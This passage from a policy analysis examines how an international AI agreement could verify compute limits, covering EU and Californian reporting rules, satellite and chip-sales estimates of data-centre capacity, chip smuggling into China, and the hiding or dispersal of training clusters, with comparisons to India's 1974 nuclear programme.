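Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers must also record how much computing and time training took, and give these records to the Commission's AI Office on request. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider did not report, it can classify the model itself. It can also demand documents and test models. But the Act does not require developers to list their clusters, and it regulates models placed on the European market, so a model that its owner keeps secret could fall outside it.

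A separate EU directive on energy efficiency, adopted in 2023, does cover sites. Operators must publish yearly figures, such as energy and water use, for any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, which is enough for about 400 H100s. The figures do not cover the jobs the chips ran, and data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

The United States briefly had a federal rule that came closer to requiring owners to declare their clusters. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kimpson and colleagues describe this duty as temporary. The order also required owners to report the location and capacity of any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100-equivalents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Near-Term Verification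 Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies send reports twice a year to the American export-control agency.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish a safety plan and send the state summaries of the risks they find in models they use internally. The law protects employees who report certain dangers, which might expose an unreported project, but developers don't have to disclose where their clusters are or what each one does.

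None of these laws provides for a search for unreported computing sites. The Commission can act on a model it hears about, and California can act on an employee's report, but in both cases someone else has to notice first.

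## What counts of chips and data centres reveal

Private researchers already look for large computing sites, although they have no right to enter them. They read permits, buy satellite images and estimate chip sales, much as foreign governments photographed Trombay and worked out its plutonium output from the reactor's power. Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that publishes a catalogue of large AI data centres and separate estimates of how many AI chips companies have sold and who owns them.

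### How analysts find and measure a data centre

A search usually starts with a tip, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the site catalogue lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts as common sources. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts looked through satellite images of the county. They noticed a large area of cleared land and buildings that resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including new Amazon and Microsoft sites they saw while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus complex in Ohio.

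A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so analysts look at the equipment around it. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units, boxes with fans on top, are usually on the roof or beside the walls. Rows of diesel generators supply backup power, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Substations are mostly outdoors in the United States but often indoors in China.

Permits supply some of the missing information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American operator normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, though this match is becoming less reliable at the largest sites.

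The analysts then estimate electrical power from the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from the power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other sources of heat

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of other computing equipment

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies about 212 megawatts of cooling.

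Few estimates are that close. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

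Estimating the number of chips from a site's power adds more error, because the analysts usually have to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. They revise these guesses as evidence arrives. In November 2026 they cut their estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Even a perfect estimate would give only the site's capacity, and cloud companies often keep secret which AI developer rents a building.

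### How much the catalogue covers

The catalogue has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered about 15% of the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. *Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 data note, put the share at 26% at the end of March. By September the share was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by 3 December it had reached 46%.

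Epoch AI now lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

The 46% is uncertain (the 90% confidence interval is 30% to 79%) because it depends on an estimate of all the AI computing in the world. The five largest sites have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that ratio all 99 sites would have about 17 million. If the catalogue covers 79% of the world total, fewer than 5 million H100-equivalents are outside it, and if it covers 30%, about 40 million are. These figures are probably somewhat high, because sites with older chips have fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt, but both are far larger than the roughly 3,200 that can reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

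Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, gives priority to big ones and started with the United States. It warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. The catalogue's share tripled in about a year partly because the analysts kept looking, which suggests that anyone could have found many of the missing sites. But the analysts presumably found the easiest ones first, so the tripling is a poor guide to how many more they could find.

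### Counting chips and their owners

Estimates of the number of AI chips in the world start from company accounts, since outsiders can't count the chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from AI chips by an estimated average price. For Google's chips, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps to design and supply them. Amazon's numbers are harder to establish. The estimate of 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025 rests largely on two big data centres and a judgement that they hold about half of the total.

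A second set of estimates divides the chips among owners. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership describes how researchers use financial analysts' estimates to split that revenue among companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and check the result against each company's capital spending. This gives a plausible share for each company, but nobody has followed individual chips from the factory to a building.

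In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used these data to examine how well an AI agreement could be enforced. It put the world's total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, with 15% of them at sites catalogued by Epoch AI. The owners of 15.7 million chips were known. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed in the data to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

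The figures are in H100-equivalents, not chips, as Epoch AI explains in its ownership data. A million H100-equivalents could be 1.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips or about 430,000 of Google's TPUv7s. This conversion uses 8-bit operations, so a 16-bit comparison would give different results for some chips. The 15% is older than the total beside it. By the end of March 2026, the catalogue covered 5.2 million of the same 20.2 million, or 26%.

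The total is also well out of date. It matches Epoch AI's estimate that companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running, and the rest were probably in transit or awaiting installation. Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

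The broad pattern of ownership is clearer than the exact numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. It put Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

### Unlocated, unattributed and hidden chips

A chip can be missing from a public list without anyone having hidden it, so neither the 4.5 million left over nor the 54% outside the site catalogue measures hidden capacity.

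Suppose Microsoft installs 5,000 chips in a data centre that opened in 2015. The ownership estimates would include them because Microsoft bought them, but the site catalogue probably wouldn't. The chips would then count as unlocated, even though the local electricity company knows where the building is.

In other cases, analysts know where chips are but not who owns or uses them. According to Epoch AI, a data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, but the published table lists no owner or user for them.

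A deliberately hidden chip is one that its owner has tried to keep from would-be inspectors, and that owner may be well known. A large cloud company could buy chips openly and install them in a secret building for a government, and the estimates would still credit them to the company. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that the number of chips without a traceable owner, about a million, would roughly limit the size of the largest hidden cluster, but this is true only if no known owner is hiding chips.

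The leftover figure is also too large to serve as an estimate of suspicious chips, because it includes chips that Chinese companies bought legally. Other owners include Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, and dozens of smaller cloud companies. Many of these chips would be easy to find by asking their owners.

An auditor also cannot find hidden chips by subtracting the known ones from the total, because the total is too uncertain. The difference between 2 and 3 million Trainium2 chips is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 200 clusters that could each reach the EU's threshold in 90 days. The plutonium estimates for CIRUS had the same weakness. They could show that India had enough plutonium for a bomb, but not that any was missing.

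### A satellite search without tips

Epoch AI's method works best when someone has already mentioned a site. An inspectorate looking for hidden clusters would want to search a whole country without such help. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a classifier that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the available sample but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

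Cooling equipment probably explains the difference. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are rare on buildings of that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket.

The 3.2-megawatt site is the most worrying of those the classifier missed. At about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a site that size could hold 3,200, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak performance. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the same time, an operator would need about 32 megawatts, which is well within the size range where the classifier missed no sites.

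But the sample is too small to give a precise detection rate, even for ordinary sites. Four misses out of four are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as high as 53%. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites. Detecting all of them would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74% if there were ten, or 90% if there were thirty.

A larger sample would make these figures more precise, but it would still leave out hidden data centres, because researchers can score a classifier only on buildings whose use they know. The builders of a hidden data centre could put the cooling equipment indoors, or choose a factory that already has cooling towers. The training data included no sites whose owners had tried to defeat the classifier, so its score can't be used to estimate how many such sites it would find.

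Even some ordinary data centres lack the usual external signs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips and so probably draws more than 10 megawatts. Analysts can recognise these buildings because Amazon has built many like them, but they would have a harder time with a single building of unfamiliar design.

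A national search also has to avoid too many false alarms. If a country has a million buildings of suitable size and the program wrongly flags one in a thousand, investigators will have a thousand buildings to rule out. They could narrow the list with electricity records, but only if the utilities cooperate.

### Checking company claims in Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images are more useful once an analyst knows where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with company statements and public records about them.

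The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the data-centre company Khazna planned a 100-megawatt site. On 15 October 2024 the company announced that construction had begun, and a free satellite image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also expected to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but that April it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

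At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, though the company's permits covered 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. It got approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The spring photographs were taken from a chartered aircraft, but the study notes that satellite images could have served as well.

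Capacity is harder to judge than the number of turbines. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300 megawatts. Estimates this rough can show that a site is far larger than its owner says, but they can't reveal a few thousand undeclared chips inside it.

In both places, the analyst could check whether a public statement was correct, but not whether the companies had disclosed all their sites, because the companies had announced these sites themselves. The study concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for finding data centres from scratch, partly because recent images are harder to obtain and a finished building changes little.

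### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best evidence that large numbers of chips can disappear from official records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing and roughly a third of China's.

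The researchers reached this estimate by combining two methods. They first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then reduced the total for claims that might be false and increased it for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Separately, they multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the amount each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The two results are reasonably close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both rely partly on journalists' reports and some of the same chips probably appear twice.

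The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. The researchers considered detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible and chose 25% as their middle value, influenced by the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 300,000 alleged H100-equivalents had reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 375,000, and a rate of 10% a total of 3 million.

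Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged total. The larger led to an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that they sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China, but specifically trace only $510 million worth there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Journalists reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An auditor could find this kind of shortfall by checking serial numbers at a declared cluster. No court has established that the missing 50,000 chips went to China, and without them the alleged total would fall by about 40%.

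The proven cases are much smaller. In one involving a company called Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

Evidence from Chinese markets and trade statistics also points to large-scale smuggling. Researchers for CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A gap this large in a product under export controls is suspicious, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

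Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so buyers have little reason to hide them from their own government. If China joined an agreement and declared its clusters honestly, many of these chips might appear in its declaration. American officials cannot inspect the chips now, even where they know or suspect who has them. In this respect the chips are more like the Trombay plant than a secret plant.

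The estimates also do not show how many of the chips are in one place. Half of one per cent of 660,000 chips is 3,300, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days if one buyer connected them all. Reporters found many Chinese sellers handling a few dozen chips a month and some deals for thousands, so both small, scattered purchases and clusters of about 3,300 chips are plausible.

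## Studies of hidden and dispersed training

Public lists probably omit many clusters large enough to exceed the EU's threshold. Several researchers have therefore tried to estimate how large a cluster could get before outsiders found it, and how much computing power a government could keep outside a treaty. Others have studied operators who train one model across many small sites instead of in one large cluster.

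### Detection by facility size

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the signs that distinguish a data centre from an ordinary building weaken as the data centre gets smaller. They assumed that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about one megawatt.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Others with similar electricity use | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | The biggest data centres and factories | Likely |
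| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines and factories | Mostly likely |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of American businesses | Infeasible from outside |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so clusters just below the threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents lack the clearest visible sign. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have the kind of air conditioning it needs. Drones and aircraft can photograph much finer detail than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and they need permission to fly over the country.

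Electricity records are a separate source of evidence. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A utility would notice a new customer of that size without knowing whether it was training AI.

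Other methods are better suited to checking a suspected site than to searching a country. A training run's distinctive traffic passes between chips inside the building, and little of it is visible on outside networks. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment must be close to the site. Employees and sales records can reveal a site of any size, but a small one has fewer staff and leaves fewer records.

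Combining methods helps if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose satellites would find 60% of sites of a certain size and electricity records would also find 60%. If the failures are independent, both methods miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of sites. But an owner who has hidden a building from satellites has probably thought about its electricity use too, so the two methods would tend to miss the same sites, and in the worst case both would miss 40%.

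Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately concealed site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They do not estimate the probability that such a site would escape detection, and there is too little public evidence to do so. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that underwater sites are a less likely way to evade a treaty than underground or disguised sites on land, but that they still pose some risk.

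Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 threshold is based on a single piece of public research, Clymer's satellite classifier. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites and that their own treatment of concealment leaves a wide range of possibilities open. Their analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. It also omits legal and political obstacles, which mattered most at Trombay.

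They nevertheless expect that as the permitted amount of computing falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of an agreement. An inspector can monitor a known chip whether its cluster has 100 chips or 100,000, but smaller clusters are harder to find. If governments could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

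### What a hidden cluster could train

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the computing limits from four proposed treaties, and the highest threshold for a ban is 1,000 times the lowest. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and ban it above 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban it above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^25 and ban training above 10^27, as would Aguirre.

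The table shows what clusters of different sizes could do in 90 days at 40% of peak. Each cluster would also exceed the limits in the rows above it.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | MIRI's monitoring threshold, 10^22 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | MIRI's ban, 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | The EU's threshold, Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban and both licensing thresholds, 10^25 |
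| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | California's threshold, 10^26 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues' and Aguirre's bans, 10^27 |

A strict treaty is therefore the hardest to enforce by searching. An operator could break MIRI's ban in 90 days with about 320 H100-equivalents, far fewer than the 10,000 at which satellite detection becomes fairly reliable. Breaking a ban at 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take about 320,000, which would be difficult to hide. But the higher limit permits much more powerful models, so its drafters have to be confident that nothing below it is dangerous.

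Two of the proposals also cap a cluster's speed, because a smaller cluster can reach a FLOP limit by running for longer. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20, or about 100,000. Inspectors would still have to find a cluster to enforce a speed cap.

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. In 90 days, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would do less than a third of 10^26 FLOP, and one of 100,000 would do about three times 10^26. Epoch AI extrapolated earlier growth to project about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, counting only publicly announced models whose training compute it could estimate.

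Developers now have much larger clusters than they did then. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's catalogue, could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak, nearly 15 times as much as the hidden cluster of 100,000. The hidden cluster's operator could match the computing used to train a leading model of early 2025 but would be far behind the largest companies today. That gap is more reassuring if the rule is meant to keep a rival from overtaking everyone else than if it is meant to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed level of danger.

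### Training spread over many small sites

When developers train a model on many chips, they usually give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different part of the data. The groups calculate how the model should change, combine their results, and repeat. They normally exchange results over very fast connections, because over the ordinary internet the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Some newer methods let each group train separately for many steps before exchanging results. This reduces the traffic and makes it more practical to put the groups in different buildings, though it usually makes training less efficient.

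Such methods weaken any rule that depends on cluster size. If owners have to register clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, 2,000 separate sites with 16 each would not have to be registered, although together they have 32,000 and can perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An inspector who checked each site separately would find nothing that had to be declared.

MIRI's draft treaty tried to prevent this through its definition of a cluster, which covered more than 16 H100-equivalents if they were in the same place, shared a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or were "networked to perform workloads together". A dispersed training run was therefore illegal under the draft. But an inspector who found one small site would have trouble proving that it was part of an undeclared network, because an identical site working alone would be outside the rule and the owner could deny any link to other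 sites.

The drafters had relied partly on slow connections to make dispersed training impractical. Few homes or ordinary businesses have an internet connection as fast as 25 gigabits a second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation that tests this assumption by estimating how efficiently a network of small sites could train a model. The simulation also covers networks that group sites into levels or divide one model among several sites. It extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

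As a result, MIRI added a rule that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have that much in total.

Memory matters because a site must either hold the whole model during training or split it with other sites, which means constantly sending intermediate results over the internet. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model with roughly 80 billion parameters, before allowing for other working data. The memory limit also restricts how many slower chips a site can have. If a chip had a fifth of an H100's speed but the same memory, the speed limit alone would allow 80 of them at an unregistered site, while the memory limit would allow 16.

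According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model as large as today's leading ones and requires five times as many sites. MIRI gave no error range for either figure, and in April 2026 it described the full research report as forthcoming. Increases in both are easy to believe, since smaller sites have to exchange more data over slow connections. The exact figures are less certain because they depend on extrapolation and on which chips the operator has.

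MIRI also argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would probably report it. This is reasonable for a very large run. At 40% of peak performance, it would take about 20,000 sites with 16 H100-equivalents each to perform 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. But the ban MIRI proposes starts at 10^24 FLOP, which 20 such sites could reach in the same time. Even if slow connections halved their efficiency, 40 sites would be enough.

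The number of sites makes a great difference to the chance of exposure. Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance of being noticed during the run, independently of the others. The chance that someone notices at least one of *n* sites is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The chance of noticing at least one site is about 2% for 20 sites, 86% for 2,000 and almost 100% for 20,000. Noticing one site would not necessarily expose the network, although MIRI suggests that inspectors might find evidence there linking it to others. Dispersal therefore looks like a poor way to hide a run as large as those of the leading companies, but a more serious problem for a treaty with a very low limit.

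### How much computing could escape a treaty

A government that wanted a hidden cluster could also divert chips before a treaty took effect. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, considered this possibility for *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development and move nearly all their AI chips to data centres open to each other's inspectors.

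The project's supplement on covert projects considers a scenario in which China begins diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that both the American monitoring and the Chinese diversion are competent. In the comments on a follow-up post, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, one reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a reply explained that this figure did not yet account for detection.

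The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so these percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median is 1.5 million, about the size of Colossus 2. In 90 days at 40% of peak, the range could perform between 6.2 × 10^26 and 8.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The lower figure is about six times California's threshold.

The project's team worries less about this than the totals might suggest, because they expect the legal projects to have far more computing power. The covert project in one branch of their scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world total. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the hidden share at 1.5%, just above the top of the 80% range. He reports that, by the project's calculations, a hidden effort with that share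 would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That conclusion depends on how strongly a shortage of chips slows AI research. AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would go six times slower (80% range 3.5 to 8). If the same ratio applied to each further factor of ten, a project with a hundredth of the computing would be 6 × 6 = 36 times slower (range about 12 to 64). Progress that took a legal project one month would then take the hidden one three years on the central estimate, but only one year at the fast end. Lowering the assumed ratio from 6 to 3.5 would therefore remove most of the warning time.

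Thomas Larsen, who wrote the follow-up post, acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. He thinks further work could improve the analysis considerably. The 80% range is based on the team's judgement, not on a record of similar cases, since no government has ever had to account for all its AI chips.

Chip smuggling is the closest real comparison, and it has been larger than the hiding the AI Futures Project expects. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 1.4% of the roughly 20 million sold by then. That share is also the top of the AI Futures Project's range for hidden chips. The two estimates may still be compatible, because China might declare many of the smuggled chips under a treaty, and the export controls were much weaker than the monitoring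 the scenario assumes. But if American monitoring under a treaty were no better than recent enforcement, the upper limit for hidden chips should probably be higher than 1.4%.

### If dangerous models need less computing

All these estimates become less reassuring if researchers find ways to train dangerous models with less computing power. Suppose training a model with a certain ability now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days, and better methods cut the number of chips needed by a factor of three each year. After two years it would take about 11,000, close to the smallest cluster that satellites find reliably. After four years it would take about 1,200, and after six years about 140. If the requirement only halves each year, it would fall to 10,000 in a little over three years and to 1,000 in nearly seven.

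Koopmanschap and Barten expect faster chips and training over slow connections to make even an unchanged threshold harder to enforce. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that once a dangerous model can be trained on an ordinary university's hardware, agreements between countries that do not trust each other become impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

Critics of the AI Futures Project think its plan could bring that point closer. The plan requires companies to publish their research, and regulators then ban any methods they consider too dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a government or company could secretly use all the banned methods at once and gain a large advantage almost immediately. A hidden project would not have to discover the methods itself, so a shortage of chips might not slow it enough to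 protect anyone. In an online discussion of the scenario hosted by the project's readers, one critic went further and predicted that open research would probably produce a method efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware.

The defenders reply that most improvements in methods depend on large experiments. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion estimated the share at about 90%, which would make a small laboratory unlikely to find a way around the need for computing. Even if that estimate is right, the remaining 10% could include an important discovery. The plan also tries to slow research into new methods and get most progress from additional chips, because knowledge of a method can reach a covert project far more easily than a shipment of chips can. This is sensible, but it requires regulators to judge which discoveries are dangerous before someone uses them.

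Some critics would limit the number of chips instead, or dismantle the factories that make them. Physical equipment is easier to count than ideas, and AI Futures Project accepts that a version of its plan based on limiting computing would be easier to enforce. But such limits could make an existing hidden cluster more valuable. A reply in the AI Futures Project discussion points out that 100,000 hidden chips give little advantage while legal projects have many millions, but might give a large one if everyone else has stopped. The critic who proposed dismantling the factories put the odds that spies would find such a project above 70%, and noted that most AI chips seem to fail after about five years of use. Without replacements, the hidden cluster would gradually shrink.

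## How far the nuclear comparison holds, and which remedies carry over

The table sets each part of India's 1974 programme beside its nearest equivalent in AI. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces.

| India, 1974 | Nearest AI equivalent | What they share | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS, the reactor from Canada | Imported AI chips | The supplier can set conditions before the sale | Owners can move chips to another building or rent them out over the internet |
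| American heavy water | High-bandwidth memory | Few suppliers make it, and the process needs it | Manufacturers build the memory into the chip, so nobody can withhold it separately after the sale |
| Trombay reprocessing plant | A cluster outside any agreement | The sensitive step happens where no inspector may go | Reprocessing needs a special plant, while training uses the same chips as ordinary services |
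| Separated plutonium | The finished model's weights | Each is the product that the rules exist to control | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |
| The explosion at Pokhran | Release of the model | Outsiders learn what the state can do | A developer can use a model for years without announcing it |

### Differences between plutonium and computing

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and equipment that has handled it keeps traces for decades. Inspectors could therefore date North Korea's reprocessing at Yongbyon two or three years after it happened. A finished training run leaves little comparable evidence. The next job overwrites the chips' memory, leaving logs, bills, saved copies of the model and staff recollections. The operator controls most of these and can delete the files. An inspector who reached a hidden cluster a year late might establish that the chips had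 been there and drawn power, but probably not what they had computed. AI auditors therefore need to collect evidence during training.

Copying is a further problem. Material accounts work because a gram of plutonium can be in only one place at a time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 trillion bytes, which fit on a portable drive or can be sent abroad over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. The sender still has the original, so nothing is missing from the accounts. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative* in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, points out that if a forbidden run is detected after the operator has trained and copied the model, other governments learn about it too late to have any warning.

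Chips are easier than uranium to control at the source. India mined its own uranium and made some of its own heavy water, but few countries could make their own advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, describes a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, however, so this advantage may not last.

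The drawback is that chips have many lawful uses. An operator may use a cluster to answer customers' questions by day and train a model at night, and Daley notes that the cluster may also be used for intelligence and military work. Daley borrows a comparison from the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are fairly easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The purpose of a big training cluster is as hard to judge as a fermenter's, even though the cluster is as conspicuous as a silo.

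A nuclear test also shows other countries that controls have failed, and India's led suppliers to tighten their rules. A government that secretly trained a powerful model could use it for research or cyberattacks without anyone abroad learning that the model existed. Members of an AI agreement would then have no reason to repair the agreement and would struggle to judge their inspectors' record.

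### What MIRI's draft would cover

MIRI's draft is the most detailed attempt to adapt nuclear remedies to AI, with a commentary on the precedents for each of its 15 articles. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, where either could veto any decision, and a technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections. The draft would restrict research into better training methods as well as training itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

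The draft is the equivalent of a comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreement. It covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a member's territory, regardless of who made the chips or what they are used for. This includes military data centres, although foreign inspectors might get less access to them. A member that kept a known but uninspected site like the Trombay plant would be breaking the agreement.

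### Registers of chips

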